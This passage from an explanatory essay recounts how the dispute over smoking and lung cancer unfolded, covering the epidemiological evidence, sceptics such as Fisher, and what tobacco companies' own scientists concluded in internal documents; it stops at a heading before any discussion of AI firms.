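# What tobacco companies knew about smoking, what they told the public, and what the case suggests about AI firms

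## What was the dispute over smoking, and who took part in it?

The dispute over smoking ran from the early 1950s to the late 1990s, mainly in the United States and Britain. It concerned whether cigarettes cause lung cancer and other diseases, and later whether nicotine is addictive. University and government researchers made the case against smoking, and medical societies and health authorities accepted it over about a decade. The cigarette manufacturers maintained that nobody had scientifically proven that smoking causes disease. Internal company papers, which emerged through leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s, show that many of the manufacturers' own scientists disagreed. The dispute has become a standard comparison for people asking whether an industry believes its own reassurances, including some critics of AI firms.

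### The rise of lung cancer

Lung cancer was rare in most rich countries until the early twentieth century, according to the review *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (2020). In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), the physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill reported that deaths from the disease in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, a roughly fifteenfold increase that population growth could not explain. In the United States, deaths rose from fewer than 3,000 in 1930 to 18,000 in 1950 and 41,000 in 1962, according to *Introduction, Summaries, and Conclusions* by the Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health (1964). American cigarette consumption also rose, from 111 billion in 1933 to about 433 billion twenty years later, according to TIME's *Medicine* column of November 1953.

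Two rising curves prove very little, and doctors had other explanations. Some thought the disease had always been there and hospitals were getting better at spotting it. But the British statistician Percy Stocks pointed out that recorded deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities. Those who accepted that the rise was real could still blame coal smoke, car exhaust or the tar on new roads. Doll and Hill both smoked at the time, and Doll first suspected cars. In a memoir, *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, Doll (2000) recalled finding tobacco an unattractive theory because consumption per person had grown only a little and nobody could say why cigarettes should be so much worse than the pipes and cigars they had replaced.

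### The 1950 studies, and what relative risk means

In 1950, five studies linking smoking to lung cancer in men appeared within nine months, according to *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005). All were case-control studies, in which researchers ask people who have a disease (the cases) and similar people who do not (the controls) about their past. German researchers had used the method to study smoking in 1939 and 1943, but few English-speaking scientists noticed.

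The two largest studies mattered most. In the American study, Ernest Wynder, still a medical student, worked with Evarts Graham, a distinguished chest surgeon and heavy smoker. Among 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers, against 14.6% of comparable hospital patients. In the British study, Doll and Hill's interviewers questioned 709 lung-cancer patients in twenty London hospitals and, for each one, a patient of the same sex and about the same age who did not have cancer. Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year.

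Researchers usually measure such a link by the relative risk, which is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. A relative risk of 1 means the two rates are equal, and 2 means the rate is twice as high among the exposed. A case-control study cannot measure these rates directly, because the researchers decide how many sick and healthy people to interview. When a disease is rare, though, a simple ratio approximates the relative risk. Here is the calculation for the 1,298 men in Doll and Hill's study.

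| | Lung cancer | No cancer | Cases per control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 647 | 622 | 647 ÷ 622 = 1.04 |
| Non-smokers | 2 | 27 | 2 ÷ 27 = 0.074 |
| Estimated relative risk | | | 1.04 ÷ 0.074 ≈ 14 |

Thun gives the same figure of 14, and nearly 7 for Wynder and Graham's study, and notes that the method for calculating these numbers did not exist in 1950. The 14 is a rough estimate because it depends on just two non-smokers with cancer. A conventional 95% interval runs from about 3, which is still a tripling, to about 59.

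Relative risk is easy to misread as the chance of falling ill. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 non-smokers eventually died of lung cancer. If the relative risk for smokers were 14, then 70 in every 1,000 of them would die of it, and the other 930 would die of something else. Almost everyone could therefore name an old man who had smoked all his life and come to no harm, which was consistent with the statistics.

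Doll and Hill also found that risk rose with the amount smoked. With the risk for non-smokers set at 1, they estimated relative risks of 6, 19, 26, 49 and 65 for people smoking about 3, 10, 20, 35 and 60 cigarettes a day. They called the assumptions behind these numbers "admittedly speculative". They were more confident that bias had not produced the link between smoking and lung cancer. The interviewers had nearly always known which patients had lung cancer, and might have pressed them harder about their smoking. But 209 of the people interviewed as lung-cancer patients turned out not to have the disease, and their smoking habits matched those of the other patients without it. If the interviewers had inflated the answers, these 209 would have looked like heavy smokers too.

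Most doctors smoked, and Thun suggests that this made them as unreceptive to the findings as the public was. Senior clinicians and cancer researchers advising the British Ministry of Health were mostly unconvinced, and Doll remembered them recommending against publicity for fear of scaring people.

### From mice to the Surgeon General

In a 1953 experiment, Wynder, Graham and their research assistant Adele Croninger used a machine to smoke cigarettes and collect the tar. They mixed the tar with acetone and painted it on the backs of mice three times a week. Of 81 mice, 44.4% developed skin cancer, according to Washington University's *The Great American Smokeout*. The painting had to go on for an average of 71 weeks, by Thun's account. Graham told reporters that the experiments had proved "beyond any doubt" that something in cigarette smoke can produce cancer. That claim was fair for tar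 on mouse skin. Extending it to human lungs needed further argument, although TIME reported that the researchers were confident in doing so.

Better evidence about people came from cohort studies, in which researchers first record the habits of a large group and then track who dies and from what cause. Because smoking is recorded first, later illness cannot distort people's memory of it, and researchers can measure actual death rates. Doll and Hill wrote to 60,000 British doctors, who were easy to trace through the medical register, and followed the 40,000 who replied. Within two and a half years, lung-cancer deaths were concentrated among cigarette smokers, especially the heaviest. Doll and Hill published results in 1954 and 1956. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn ran a similar study for the American Cancer Society, which Hammond told Doll had been intended to disprove the link. Like the British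 study, it found that smokers also died more often of coronary heart disease.

By the early 1960s there were seven cohort studies of smoking, and all of them had found a higher risk of lung cancer among smokers. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) gives their combined relative risk as 10.8, with single studies ranging from 4.9 to 20.2.

Official bodies moved at about the same pace. In 1957 a study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute declared smoking a cause of lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt". In July the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public-health doctor, said the evidence increasingly pointed to the same conclusion, and in 1959 he called smoking the principal factor in the rise of lung cancer. Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded in 1962 that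 cigarettes cause lung cancer and bronchitis.

The best-remembered statement on smoking is the Surgeon General's report of January 1964. Much of its authority came from how the government chose its authors. Officials and outside organisations drew up a list of more than 150 scientists and doctors and removed anyone who had taken a public position. Each organisation, including the industry's own lobbying body, could then veto any name without giving a reason. The ten men who remained concluded that cigarette smoking causes cancer of the lung and larynx in men. They declined to say the same of cancers of the oesophagus and bladder, for which the evidence was weaker.

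Official recognition that tobacco is addictive took longer. The 1964 committee had classed smoking as a habit, and the Surgeon General did not devote a full report to the evidence of addiction until *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (1988), which likened tobacco to drugs such as heroin and cocaine.

### Cause and mechanism

Much of the later argument depended on the easily missed difference between showing that smoking causes lung cancer and knowing how it does so. Showing that smoking is a cause means showing that fewer people would get lung cancer if they did not smoke. Explaining the mechanism also requires knowing which chemicals in the smoke act on which cells, and how. Researchers can establish the cause decades before they understand the mechanism.

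In their 1950 paper, Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing lung cancer, but a page later they wrote, "As to the nature of the carcinogen we have no evidence." They wondered whether it might be arsenic from insecticides sprayed on tobacco crops. If so, the tobacco itself would not have been the cause, but smoking the cigarettes then on sale would have been just as dangerous.

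The gap had not closed by 1964. The cancer-causing chemicals then known in smoke seemed too scarce to account for its effects. Parascandola and colleagues record that experimenters had also failed to produce lung tumours by applying smoke or tar to the lungs and airways of animals, except possibly in dogs. The bacteriologist Robert Koch had devised an older standard of proof for infections, which required scientists to isolate the germ and reproduce the disease in the laboratory. Scientists could not meet a standard like that for an illness that takes decades to appear.

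The committee explained what it used instead in a chapter called *Criteria for Judgment*. It asked:

- whether different studies agreed (consistency);
- how large the relative risk was (strength);
- how closely the exposure went with this disease in particular (specificity);
- whether the exposure came first (temporal relationship);
- whether the whole fitted with everything else known about the disease (coherence).

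No single test settled the matter. The chapter also cautions, "Statistical methods cannot establish proof of a causal relationship in an association." Industry spokesmen tended to cite only this caution. But the committee went on to say that causation is a matter of judgment that goes beyond statistics, and its members made that judgment, choosing the word "cause" after long debate. When researchers later reported lung cancer in dogs that they had made to smoke, TIME's *Medicine* column said the industry had until then called the link in humans merely a "statistical association".

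### The companies and their organisations

Six companies made nearly all American cigarettes. American Tobacco, the maker of Lucky Strike and Pall Mall, was the largest at the start of the 1950s. R.J. Reynolds sold Camel and Winston. Philip Morris was smaller, but the success of Marlboro made it the market leader by the 1980s. Brown & Williamson made Kool and Viceroy, and its London-based parent, British American Tobacco, sold cigarettes across much of the world. Lorillard was best known for Kent, an early filter cigarette. Liggett & Myers, the maker of Chesterfield, at first stayed out of the other companies' joint campaign.

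The companies began that campaign in December 1953, weeks after the news about the mice, by hiring the New York publicity firm Hill & Knowlton. In January 1954 they announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) in a newspaper advertisement known as the Frank Statement. They jointly paid for scientific research through the TIRC, which they renamed the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) in 1964, and a board of outside scientists advised on grants. In 1958 the companies added the Tobacco Institute, which handled lobbying and publicity in the United States until 1998, when they agreed to close it as part of their legal settlement with the American states.

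### Three ways to read a reassurance

Suppose a company spokesman says in 1965 that nobody has proved that smoking causes lung cancer. He is lying if he believes that smoking does cause it and wants his listeners to think the question is open. But he may believe his own reassurance, which is sincere optimism whether or not the evidence supports it, and can be both honest and self-serving. If his livelihood has shaped what he finds convincing, he has a motivated belief, though he still believes it. Or he may show what lawyers call reckless indifference, never having asked himself whether the statement is true because the answer would not change what he says.

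All three spokesmen would use the same words, which might be defensible if "proved" meant that the mechanism was known. All three could also be practicing strategic doubt, which means promoting public uncertainty because it serves them, whatever they believe about the evidence.

Company files don't necessarily show what a spokesman believed. A memo in which a staff chemist accepts that smoking causes cancer, written in the same year as the announcement, shows that the company was saying one thing internally and another in public. But the spokesman may never have seen the memo, or he may have read it and decided that the chemist was wrong.

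## When did honest doubt about smoking and disease stop being reasonable?

In 1955, many respectable scientists would have agreed with a spokesman who decided that the company chemist was wrong, but by 1975 very few would have. What the companies said should therefore be judged against what a well-informed person with nothing to gain could have believed at the time. The best evidence of that comes from scientists outside the companies who doubted the link between smoking and disease and published their reasons.

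### Fisher's objections

The most eminent sceptic was Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist who had worked out much of the modern theory of experiments. Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, accepted that lung-cancer patients smoked more than other people. He complained that nineteen investigations had repeated the same kind of observation, which could not establish a cause. If A and B go together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or some third thing may cause both. An experimenter can exclude the last two by randomisation, letting dice or random numbers decide who is exposed to A. Nobody could do this with smoking, because it would have meant forbidding a thousand teenagers ever to smoke and compelling another thousand to smoke thirty cigarettes a day. Fisher did not blame the researchers for that, but he thought they should have worked much harder to exclude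 the alternatives.

Fisher proposed two other explanations for the link between smoking and lung cancer. The first was that early cancer might lead people to smoke. Lung cancer develops over many years, perhaps with a slight inflammation that the person doesn't notice, and people reach for a cigarette when something irritates them. Fisher thought it more likely that smoking and cancer had a common cause in a person's genes. Inbred strains of mice almost always differ in the cancers they get, which suggests that genes affect cancer. If genes also influenced who took up smoking, smokers could have more lung cancer even if cigarettes were harmless.

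Fisher had some evidence that genes influence smoking, which he reprinted in a pamphlet, *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959). Identical twins, unlike fraternal twins, have the same genes. In Germany, 12 of 51 pairs of identical male twins had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. A critic suggested that identical twins copy each other. Fisher then obtained British data on female twins, which included 27 identical pairs separated at birth or soon after. Only 4 of those pairs differed in their smoking, about the same proportion as the 5 of 26 identical pairs who had grown up together.

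Fisher could cite two facts in support of his doubts. In Doll and Hill's first study, fewer of the lung-cancer patients than of the other patients said that they inhaled. Doll and Hill suspected that patients had misunderstood the question, but they left it out of their later survey of doctors, who would have understood it. Fisher also pointed out that over fifty years, smoking had spread much faster among women than among men, while lung cancer had risen faster among men.

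Fisher had ties to the tobacco industry. His first letter on the subject appeared in the British Medical Journal on 6 July 1957. Two days later a junior health minister told Parliament that Fisher was a scientific consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, the British companies' joint body (Hansard, the parliamentary record, 1957). The author's note in the 1959 pamphlet listed his medals and professorships but not the consultancy. His point about randomisation was sound whoever employed him, and he had been making it about farm plots for decades. His treatment of the evidence is harder to defend. Stolley (1991), in *When Genius Errs*, found the analysis flawed and, in a passage quoted in *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), said Fisher sounded "like a man with an axe to grind".

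### Berkson's objection

Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, worried that the people in the cohort studies were unrepresentative. Seriously ill people seldom fill in questionnaires. If ill non-smokers stayed out of a study more often than ill smokers did, the non-smokers in it would be unusually healthy, and the smokers would die at a higher rate even if smoking did no harm. Berkson also suggested that people who choose not to smoke might be "biologically self-protective", which is a hidden-factor theory like Fisher's.

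The worry about selection was reasonable and testable. Zwahlen (2009) explains in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* that this kind of distortion should fade. The people who were ill at the start die, some of the healthy fall ill, and both groups' death rates move back towards those of the general population. If smoking were harmless, the gap between smokers and non-smokers would shrink over time. Instead, the association with lung cancer was stronger later in the follow-up than earlier.

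Another objection was that smoking seemed to be linked to too many different diseases. Parascandola and colleagues record that the Surgeon General's committee considered this objection in 1964 and judged that too few diseases had clearly raised rates among smokers to cast serious doubt on the causal explanation.

Clarence Cook Little, who worked for the industry as scientific director of the TIRC, also supported Fisher's genetic theory. In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, a speech to a local cancer association, Little (1960) spoke of "the complex problem of lung cancer and all possible suspect factors".

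### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

The best answer to the genetic theory came from Cornfield, Haenszel, Hammond and colleagues (1959). In *Smoking and lung cancer*, they argued that the excess risk among smokers was too large to be a side effect of some other factor, and in an appendix they calculated how much another factor could explain.

Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene explains the whole association. Let p1 be the share of smokers who carry the gene and p0 the share of non-smokers who do. Let r be the lung-cancer rate among people without the gene, and suppose that carriers have k times that rate. Since smoking has no effect, the rate in each group depends only on how many carriers it contains:

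- Rate among smokers = r × [1 + p1(k − 1)]
- Rate among non-smokers = r × [1 + p0(k − 1)]

The relative risk that researchers observe is the first rate divided by the second, and r cancels:

Relative risk = [1 + p1(k − 1)] ÷ [1 + p0(k − 1)]

This can never exceed p1 ÷ p0. To see why, write the claim without fractions:

p0 × [1 + p1(k − 1)] ≤ p1 × [1 + p0(k − 1)]

Multiplying out the inequality gives the term p0 × p1 × (k − 1) on both sides. Subtracting it leaves p0 ≤ p1, which must hold because the gene can explain the relative risk only if it is more common among smokers. The relative risk also cannot exceed k, since the top of the fraction is at most k and the bottom is at least 1.

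By 1959 smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. For a gene to explain this, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and multiply the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold. Even being nine times as common would be enough only if nobody without the gene ever got lung cancer. The table shows the case where carriers have twenty times the usual risk.

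| Non-smokers with the gene | Smokers who must have it, at the very least | Smokers who must have it if it multiplies risk by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 51% |
| 5% | 45% | 87% |
| 10% | 90% | impossible |
| 20% | impossible | impossible |

For heavy smokers the relative risk was about sixty, so the gene would have to be sixty times as common among them as among non-smokers. It would also have to be more common the more people smoked. Surgeon General Burney (1959) reported yearly lung-cancer death rates in one cohort of 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. The gene would need to be at least 7, 12 and 24 times as common in the three smoking groups as among non-smokers. Former smokers had lower rates, especially ten or more years after quitting, so the gene would have to be rarer in them too. Fisher replied that such gradients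 merely restated the original association, and that any theory explaining the association would explain them. That is true if the gene matches smoking habits closely enough, but the theory then has to assume a very close match.

The inequality does not prove Fisher wrong, because a gene carried by 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers is logically possible. Zwahlen concedes that the 1959 paper could not truly refute every counter-argument. But Fisher's twin data showed that genes have some influence on smoking and gave no information about cancer, and nobody could suggest a gene or any other factor that met the conditions. Before 1959 a sceptic could reasonably say that some inherited difference might account for the figures, but after the paper he also had to explain what sort of difference could be so large.

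Fisher's other points needed new data, and most of it arrived quickly. Parascandola and colleagues report that by 1964 almost every study with adequate data had found that risk rose with inhaling, the opposite of the pattern Fisher had pointed to. The committee thought the timing counted against the idea that early cancer led people to smoke, since they generally took up cigarettes young and developed the disease late. The genetic question took longer to answer. Later studies of twins, and others that measured genes directly, found genetic differences too small to explain the link, according to the biostatistician Thomas Lumley (2013).

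### The companies' account of three periods

The cigarette makers relied on this history when the US government sued them for fraud in 1999. Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) divided it into the years before 1964, from 1964 to 1984, and after 1984.

The companies' case that doubt was reasonable is strongest for the years before 1964. Some of the doubters were government officials. Lewis Robbins, the Public Health Service's chief of cancer control, handled the smoking question there and concluded in 1961 that there was "no proof" of causation. He thought experiments were needed to settle the question and did not expect it to be settled in his lifetime. According to the companies, the National Cancer Institute's section chiefs for epidemiology, pathology, environmental cancer and carcinogenesis also wanted experimental evidence. Scientists at the institute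 had rejected the 1957 study group's verdict, and someone at the Public Health Service had called Burney's 1959 conclusion "weasel words". The government's historian, Allan Brandt, agreed under cross-examination that "[o]f course there was a controversy". He also accepted that one could reasonably date the consensus to the 1964 report.

The companies also overstated the government's concession that early statements "may not have been literally false". Government lawyers denied that a few isolated sceptics could undo a consensus. Even if the court disagreed, they said, the sceptics would show at most that some statements made before 1964 may not have been literally false. The lawyers also argued that reckless indifference to the truth could make a statement fraudulent.

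The government also replied that Brandt and the physician David Burns had dated the consensus to the mid-1950s, and that the companies had called no expert to contradict them. It argued that doubts about one study or one line of evidence did not cast doubt on the evidence as a whole, and that every comprehensive review had reached the same conclusion. It added that the companies' own scientists had found the evidence persuasive in the 1950s.

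The companies have the stronger argument about whether the link was "proven" before 1964, but not about the weight of the evidence. Officials like Robbins, who were not on the industry's side, show that a competent person could still decline to call it proven in 1961. But the proof they were waiting for would almost certainly never come, because nobody was going to run Fisher's experiment on teenagers. A standard that no feasible study could meet was no guide to what smokers should be told in the meantime. Cornfield and colleagues wrote that the doctrine of refusing to assess the evidence until the last piece was in "would be a novel one for science". Fisher himself thought it entirely rational for a smoker to quit as insurance against a danger he could not measure. He objected to frightening perhaps a hundred million people without certain knowledge, but by the same reasoning it would also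 be wrong to reassure them without it.

For the second period, Philip Morris USA and the other defendants accepted that the 1964 conclusions had become the scientific consensus. They argued that disagreeing with a consensus is not fraud, and that the committee had replaced the traditional demand for a mechanism with a new, statistical idea of causation. That account of the tradition is doubtful, since Fisher's own lecture praised John Snow, who traced cholera to contaminated water in the nineteenth century without knowing what organism was responsible. In a 1979 press release, the Tobacco Institute maintained that the link with lung cancer "has not been scientifically proven" because basic questions remained. The Department of Justice's *United States' Final Proposed Conclusions of Law* (2004) replied that many questions did remain, but that whether smoking causes disease was not among them,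 because it had been answered "by 1964 at the latest".

A few scientists continued to disagree in print. P. R. J. Burch published a book in 1975 arguing that smoking was not the main cause of lung cancer. In a letter with the same title as the book, *The Biology of Cancer*, Burch (1977) pointed out that recorded death rates had risen in step in men and women, although women had taken up cigarettes some thirty years later. The slow development of the disease answers this objection. Peto (1976), in a review of the book, also titled *The Biology of Cancer*, explained that the risk grows as the fourth or fifth power of the time since a person started smoking, so someone who has smoked for forty years has 16 to 32 times the risk of someone who has smoked equally heavily for twenty. Death rates for a whole population in a given year mix people with very different smoking histories. In 1940 most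 men of 70 had not smoked before they were 40, while men of 40 usually smoked and few women did at all. Better diagnosis had also inflated the recorded rise in both sexes at once. The long delay also resolves Fisher's puzzle about women, because in 1957 most women who smoked had not been smoking for long enough for the effect to show.

Burch still rejected the evidence after 1964 and gave an argument for doing so, but it was a poor one, and one dissenting professor could not reopen the question. From 1964, a large company that denied smoking was a cause of lung cancer needed a specific explanation of why the risk was so large, why it rose with the amount smoked and why it fell after quitting, and pointing out that the mechanism was unknown did not explain any of this.

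The companies' account of the third period covers their public statements rather than the evidence. They said that in 1984 the Tobacco Institute recognised that the public did not believe its position and began to keep its statements on the subject to a minimum. After that the companies spoke about causation only in response to others, began to call smoking a "risk factor", and by 1997 had decided to defer to the Surgeon General. But the institute still issued press releases disputing the Surgeon General's reports of 1988 and 1989. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* reports that in 2003 British American Tobacco told the US Congress that the causes of lung cancer were complex and that the mechanism had "not been scientifically established". The statement about mechanism could be defended as literally true, but a reader who did not know the difference between a cause and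 a mechanism could easily have taken it to mean that it was still unclear whether smoking caused lung cancer.

### Secondhand smoke

Secondhand smoke is a much harder case. Most studies compared non-smokers who lived with a smoker to non-smokers who did not. The relative risks were only a little above 1, and sometimes below it.

When the increase in risk is this small, the arithmetic that damaged Fisher's theory does little to rule out a hidden cause. Suppose that living with a smoker appears to raise the risk of lung cancer by 25%. A hidden factor that only tripled the risk, perhaps something in the diet or at work, could explain the whole increase if 20% of the unexposed group and 37.5% of the exposed group had it. Smokers who call themselves non-smokers also distort the comparison, because smokers tend to marry each other. If 3% of the "non-smokers" with smoking spouses secretly smoked,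 against 1% of the others, and smoking multiplied their risk by nine, the exposed group would have a 15% higher risk even if secondhand smoke were harmless.

Official committees had been wary of much larger relative risks. Parascandola and colleagues examined how the Surgeon General's reports of 1964 and 1982 treated four cancers. They found no causal claim where the pooled odds ratio, which approximates the relative risk, was below 3. The 1982 report did not call smoking a cause of bladder cancer, for which the odds ratio was about 2. That caution proved excessive, since later research clearly linked smoking to bladder cancer.

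The Surgeon General nevertheless concluded in 1986 that secondhand smoke causes disease in non-smokers. Philip Morris USA and its co-defendants could point to real disagreement then. They noted that two other major reviews published that year, by the National Research Council and the International Agency for Research on Cancer, had stopped short of the word "cause". William Blot and Joseph Fraumeni of the National Cancer Institute, who had both reviewed the Surgeon General's report, wrote in a journal editorial that there was "uncertainty" about whether secondhand smoke caused lung cancer. The defendants also listed later doubters, including Ernst Wynder in 1994, more than forty years after his study with Graham, and the editor of the British Medical Journal in 2003. The industry's lawyers drew up this list, and being on it does not show that a scientist was independent of the industry. But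 Blot and Fraumeni are hard to dismiss, and a careful scientist could have shared their uncertainty in 1986.

Later evidence went against the doubters. In a 2006 report, the Surgeon General estimated that living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30%, and that secondhand smoke raises the risk of coronary heart disease by 25 to 30%. These relative risks are still small, but researchers were confident in them because many studies agreed and because the same smoke was already known to harm smokers.

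## What did the companies' own scientists conclude about cancer?

Scientists at the cigarette companies learned about smoking and cancer from published outside studies and from their own experiments, first on the chemistry of smoke and later on animals. A company chemist who isolated an unreported carcinogen from his employer's cigarettes had a secret to keep, unlike one who accepted Doll and Hill's figures, which were in a medical journal.

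Government lawyers compiled many of the relevant papers for the fraud case in the US Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003). They quoted what helped their case, so they were unlikely to include a company scientist who thought the evidence weak. Other papers may be missing because the companies got rid of them. According to the government, Reynolds representatives destroyed numerous reports by Alan Rodgman, one of the company's chief scientists, on 17 October 1968, most of them about smoking as a cause of cancer. The next year the research department told the legal department that it could remove more reports if the company's lawsuits required it, or have the authors rewrite the objectionable sections. Philip Morris USA and the other defendants denied any fraudulent destruction of documents and called the government's allegations false or badly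 overstated.

### Smoke chemistry in the 1950s

Company laboratories were finding carcinogens in smoke before Wynder and Graham's mouse experiments made the news. In December 1952 Brown & Williamson's technical staff reported that they had partly isolated benzopyrene, a "carcinogenic hydrocarbon", from the smoke of Raleigh cigarettes.

Two months later Claude Teague, a research scientist at Reynolds, wrote an internal survey of other people's cancer research. He concluded from it that burning tobacco appeared to produce polynuclear aromatic compounds, which are molecules built from joined carbon rings, and that some of them were carcinogens. He added that clinical studies "tend to confirm the relationship between heavy and prolonged tobacco smoking" and lung cancer. The US Department of Justice cited the survey as evidence that Reynolds knew by 1953 that smoking was a cause of disease, but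 Teague did not go as far as calling it a cause. Still, someone at Reynolds had taken the evidence seriously almost a year before the company's president signed the Frank Statement.

Rodgman's research at Reynolds was ahead of what outside chemists had published. Earlier chemists had identified benzopyrene in smoke by the ultraviolet light it absorbed, but critics objected that this was not conclusive. In a 1956 paper for the company, Rodgman described isolating benzopyrene and several related compounds from the smoke of Camels, which he thought answered the objection. Outside chemists did not publish a firm isolation of benzopyrene until April 1959. Rodgman considered it "logical to assume" that benzopyrene and similar hydrocarbons made the tar carcinogenic, and he wanted a way to remove nearly all of them. In 1959 he told a Reynolds executive that the laboratory had characterised about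 thirty of these hydrocarbons. Eight caused cancer on mouse skin, and one of those eight, cholanthrene, was among three that nobody outside the company had reported.

This was a real scientific lead, but only in chemistry. Rodgman had removed one reason to doubt that smoke could cause cancer, without showing that it did so in people.

### What the British visitors heard in 1958

One chemist's memo is weak evidence of what his colleagues thought. In 1958, three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured the United States and wrote a private report on the opinions they heard, including those of senior people at the TIRC, Liggett, Philip Morris and American Tobacco. Everyone they met except H.S.N. Greene believed that smoking causes lung cancer.

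The visitors defined causation as "any chain of events which leads finally to lung cancer" in which smoking is an indispensable link. On that definition, smoking would be a cause even if it only weakened the lungs so that something else could start the tumour. Most of the people they met went further and accepted that smoke was probably a direct carcinogen in the human lung, though a very weak one. The visitors described this as the majority opinion among American scientists but "by no means the unanimous opinion".

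They also wrote that Joseph Berkson was apparently the only person in America still willing to doubt the statistical evidence, and that nobody thought his reasoning was sound. They overstated this, since Lewis Robbins, the Public Health Service official in charge of the question, was still unconvinced in 1961. On this account, many of the industry's scientists were more ready to accept the link than he was.

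The report is second-hand, and the visitors may have sought out people who agreed with them. But they worked for the industry and were writing for it, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the case against cigarettes. Their account also fits a Philip Morris memo from the same year, which quoted a company researcher who thought the evidence was "building up that heavy cigarette smoking contributes to lung cancer", alone or in combination with other factors.

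The visitors found that people at Liggett, which had stayed out of the joint campaign, privately accepted that there was a strong case against tobacco. The company planned to avoid public comment until its own research gave it something concrete to offer.

### Liggett's mice and Rodgman's 1962 memo

That research went to Arthur D. Little, Inc., a consulting firm that Liggett hired to try to replicate Wynder's mouse experiments. In a March 1961 memo, the consultants reported that cigarette tobacco contained four kinds of biologically active material: cancer-causing, cancer-promoting (helping tumours develop without starting them), poisonous, and "stimulating, pleasurable, and flavorful". Burning many other substances also seemed to produce the cancer-causing material, but tobacco apparently yielded more of it than materials made mostly of cellulose.

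Liggett and its consultants agreed to keep the findings confidential. According to the US Department of Justice, their mouse experiments had confirmed Wynder's result. If so, Liggett was concealing a replication rather than a new discovery, but the replication would still have been valuable to outsiders. The industry was disputing the evidence from mice, and it could hardly have dismissed one of its own members as biased against tobacco.

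In a 1962 memo at Reynolds, Rodgman counted 34 statistical studies showing that smoking raised the risk of lung cancer. He observed that criticism of them had been reduced to the claim that statistics cannot prove cause and effect. He called the evidence against cigarette smoke "overwhelming" and the evidence challenging it "scant". He also argued that people who blamed air pollution instead had to rely on the same kind of data they refused to accept against smoking. Rodgman quoted Berkson, whom the industry liked to cite, as acknowledging an association between smoking and deaths from all causes.

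Most of Rodgman's memo assessed outside research, but he also complained about how Reynolds treated his own. He asked how the company could plead "not guilty" or "not proven" and still justify withholding data on smoke because publication might hurt it financially. He added that he was not suggesting that Reynolds accept the health data "at face value", only that it take an active part in the research. That qualification may have been scientific caution, but it may also have been tact from an employee who wanted permission to do more research and publish it.

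In the fraud case *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Kessler (2006) similarly found that before 1964 scientists had not reached a consensus, but the companies had recognised internally that the evidence of serious harm was growing.

### After 1964

In 1967 G.F. Todd of the Tobacco Research Council, the British companies' joint research body, wrote to Brown & Williamson's general counsel about an "unavoidable paradox". The council's senior scientists accepted that smoking had been proved to cause lung cancer, but the manufacturers who controlled the council did not. Todd admitted that nobody had found the best way to handle the disagreement.

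Industry scientists also followed the experiments in which Oscar Auerbach and Cuyler Hammond made beagles smoke. A Philip Morris scientist who visited the laboratory called the experiment crude but effective, and thought that everything depended on whether qualified pathologists agreed that the dogs had cancer. In April 1970, a research manager at Gallaher, American Tobacco's British sister company, told his managing director that the results made it "highly likely" that smoke was carcinogenic to human lungs. In his closing summary he went further, saying that this had been proved "beyond all reasonable doubt".

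Researchers on Philip Morris's Project 6900 tested smoke on mice, pigs, monkeys and cats, and concluded in 1967 that filtered smoke was "no less tumorigenic than nonfiltered smoke". At the British industry's laboratories in Harrogate, mice painted with tar for two years developed tumours in proportion to the dose. Animals also developed tumours in Janus, a secret British American Tobacco programme.

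Experiments in which animals inhaled smoke were more informative than skin painting because they were closer to how people smoke. Alexander Spears of Lorillard acknowledged that a CTR study in the late 1960s or early 1970s had produced tumours in the airways of animals exposed to smoke. In a 1984 deposition, he blamed viral infections for the tumours. Infections can spoil animal experiments, but repeating the study with healthier animals could have tested his explanation.

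The government's lawyers sometimes overstated what the laboratory work showed. They described a 1973 report from Hazleton Laboratories, which went to six cigarette companies, as linking smoking to cancer, and quoted its finding that 97 of 100 mice developed skin lesions. But those mice had been given benzopyrene, already a known carcinogen, so their tumours did not show how dangerous cigarettes are.

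In an October 1976 memo, *Cigarette Smoking and Causal Relationships*, S.J. Green, a senior scientist at British American Tobacco, concluded that for certain groups of people smoking causes some diseases to be more common than they would otherwise be. The memo discussed what should count as proof and reported no new experiments. Green wrote that the industry had "retreated behind impossible demands for 'scientific proof'", although nobody had ever required such proof before taking legal or political action. He thought it would be disastrous if people generally began to require it.

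Green also sketched a safety index for cigarettes, which assumed that smoking caused 95% of lung-cancer deaths, 20% of bronchitis deaths and 15% of deaths from cardiovascular disease. He gave these figures only as an example of the assumptions such an index would need, so they can't be read as the company's secret estimates. He recommended against encouraging anyone to produce an index "at present". But he was evidently comfortable using 95% as an illustration when the industry's public position was that smoking might not cause any lung-cancer deaths.

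The companies therefore learned about cancer in people mostly from published outside studies, which Teague, Rodgman and Green all relied on. They learned from their own laboratories what was in the smoke and what it did to animals. Some of these findings were new, and they made the outside evidence harder to dismiss.

### The gentleman's agreement

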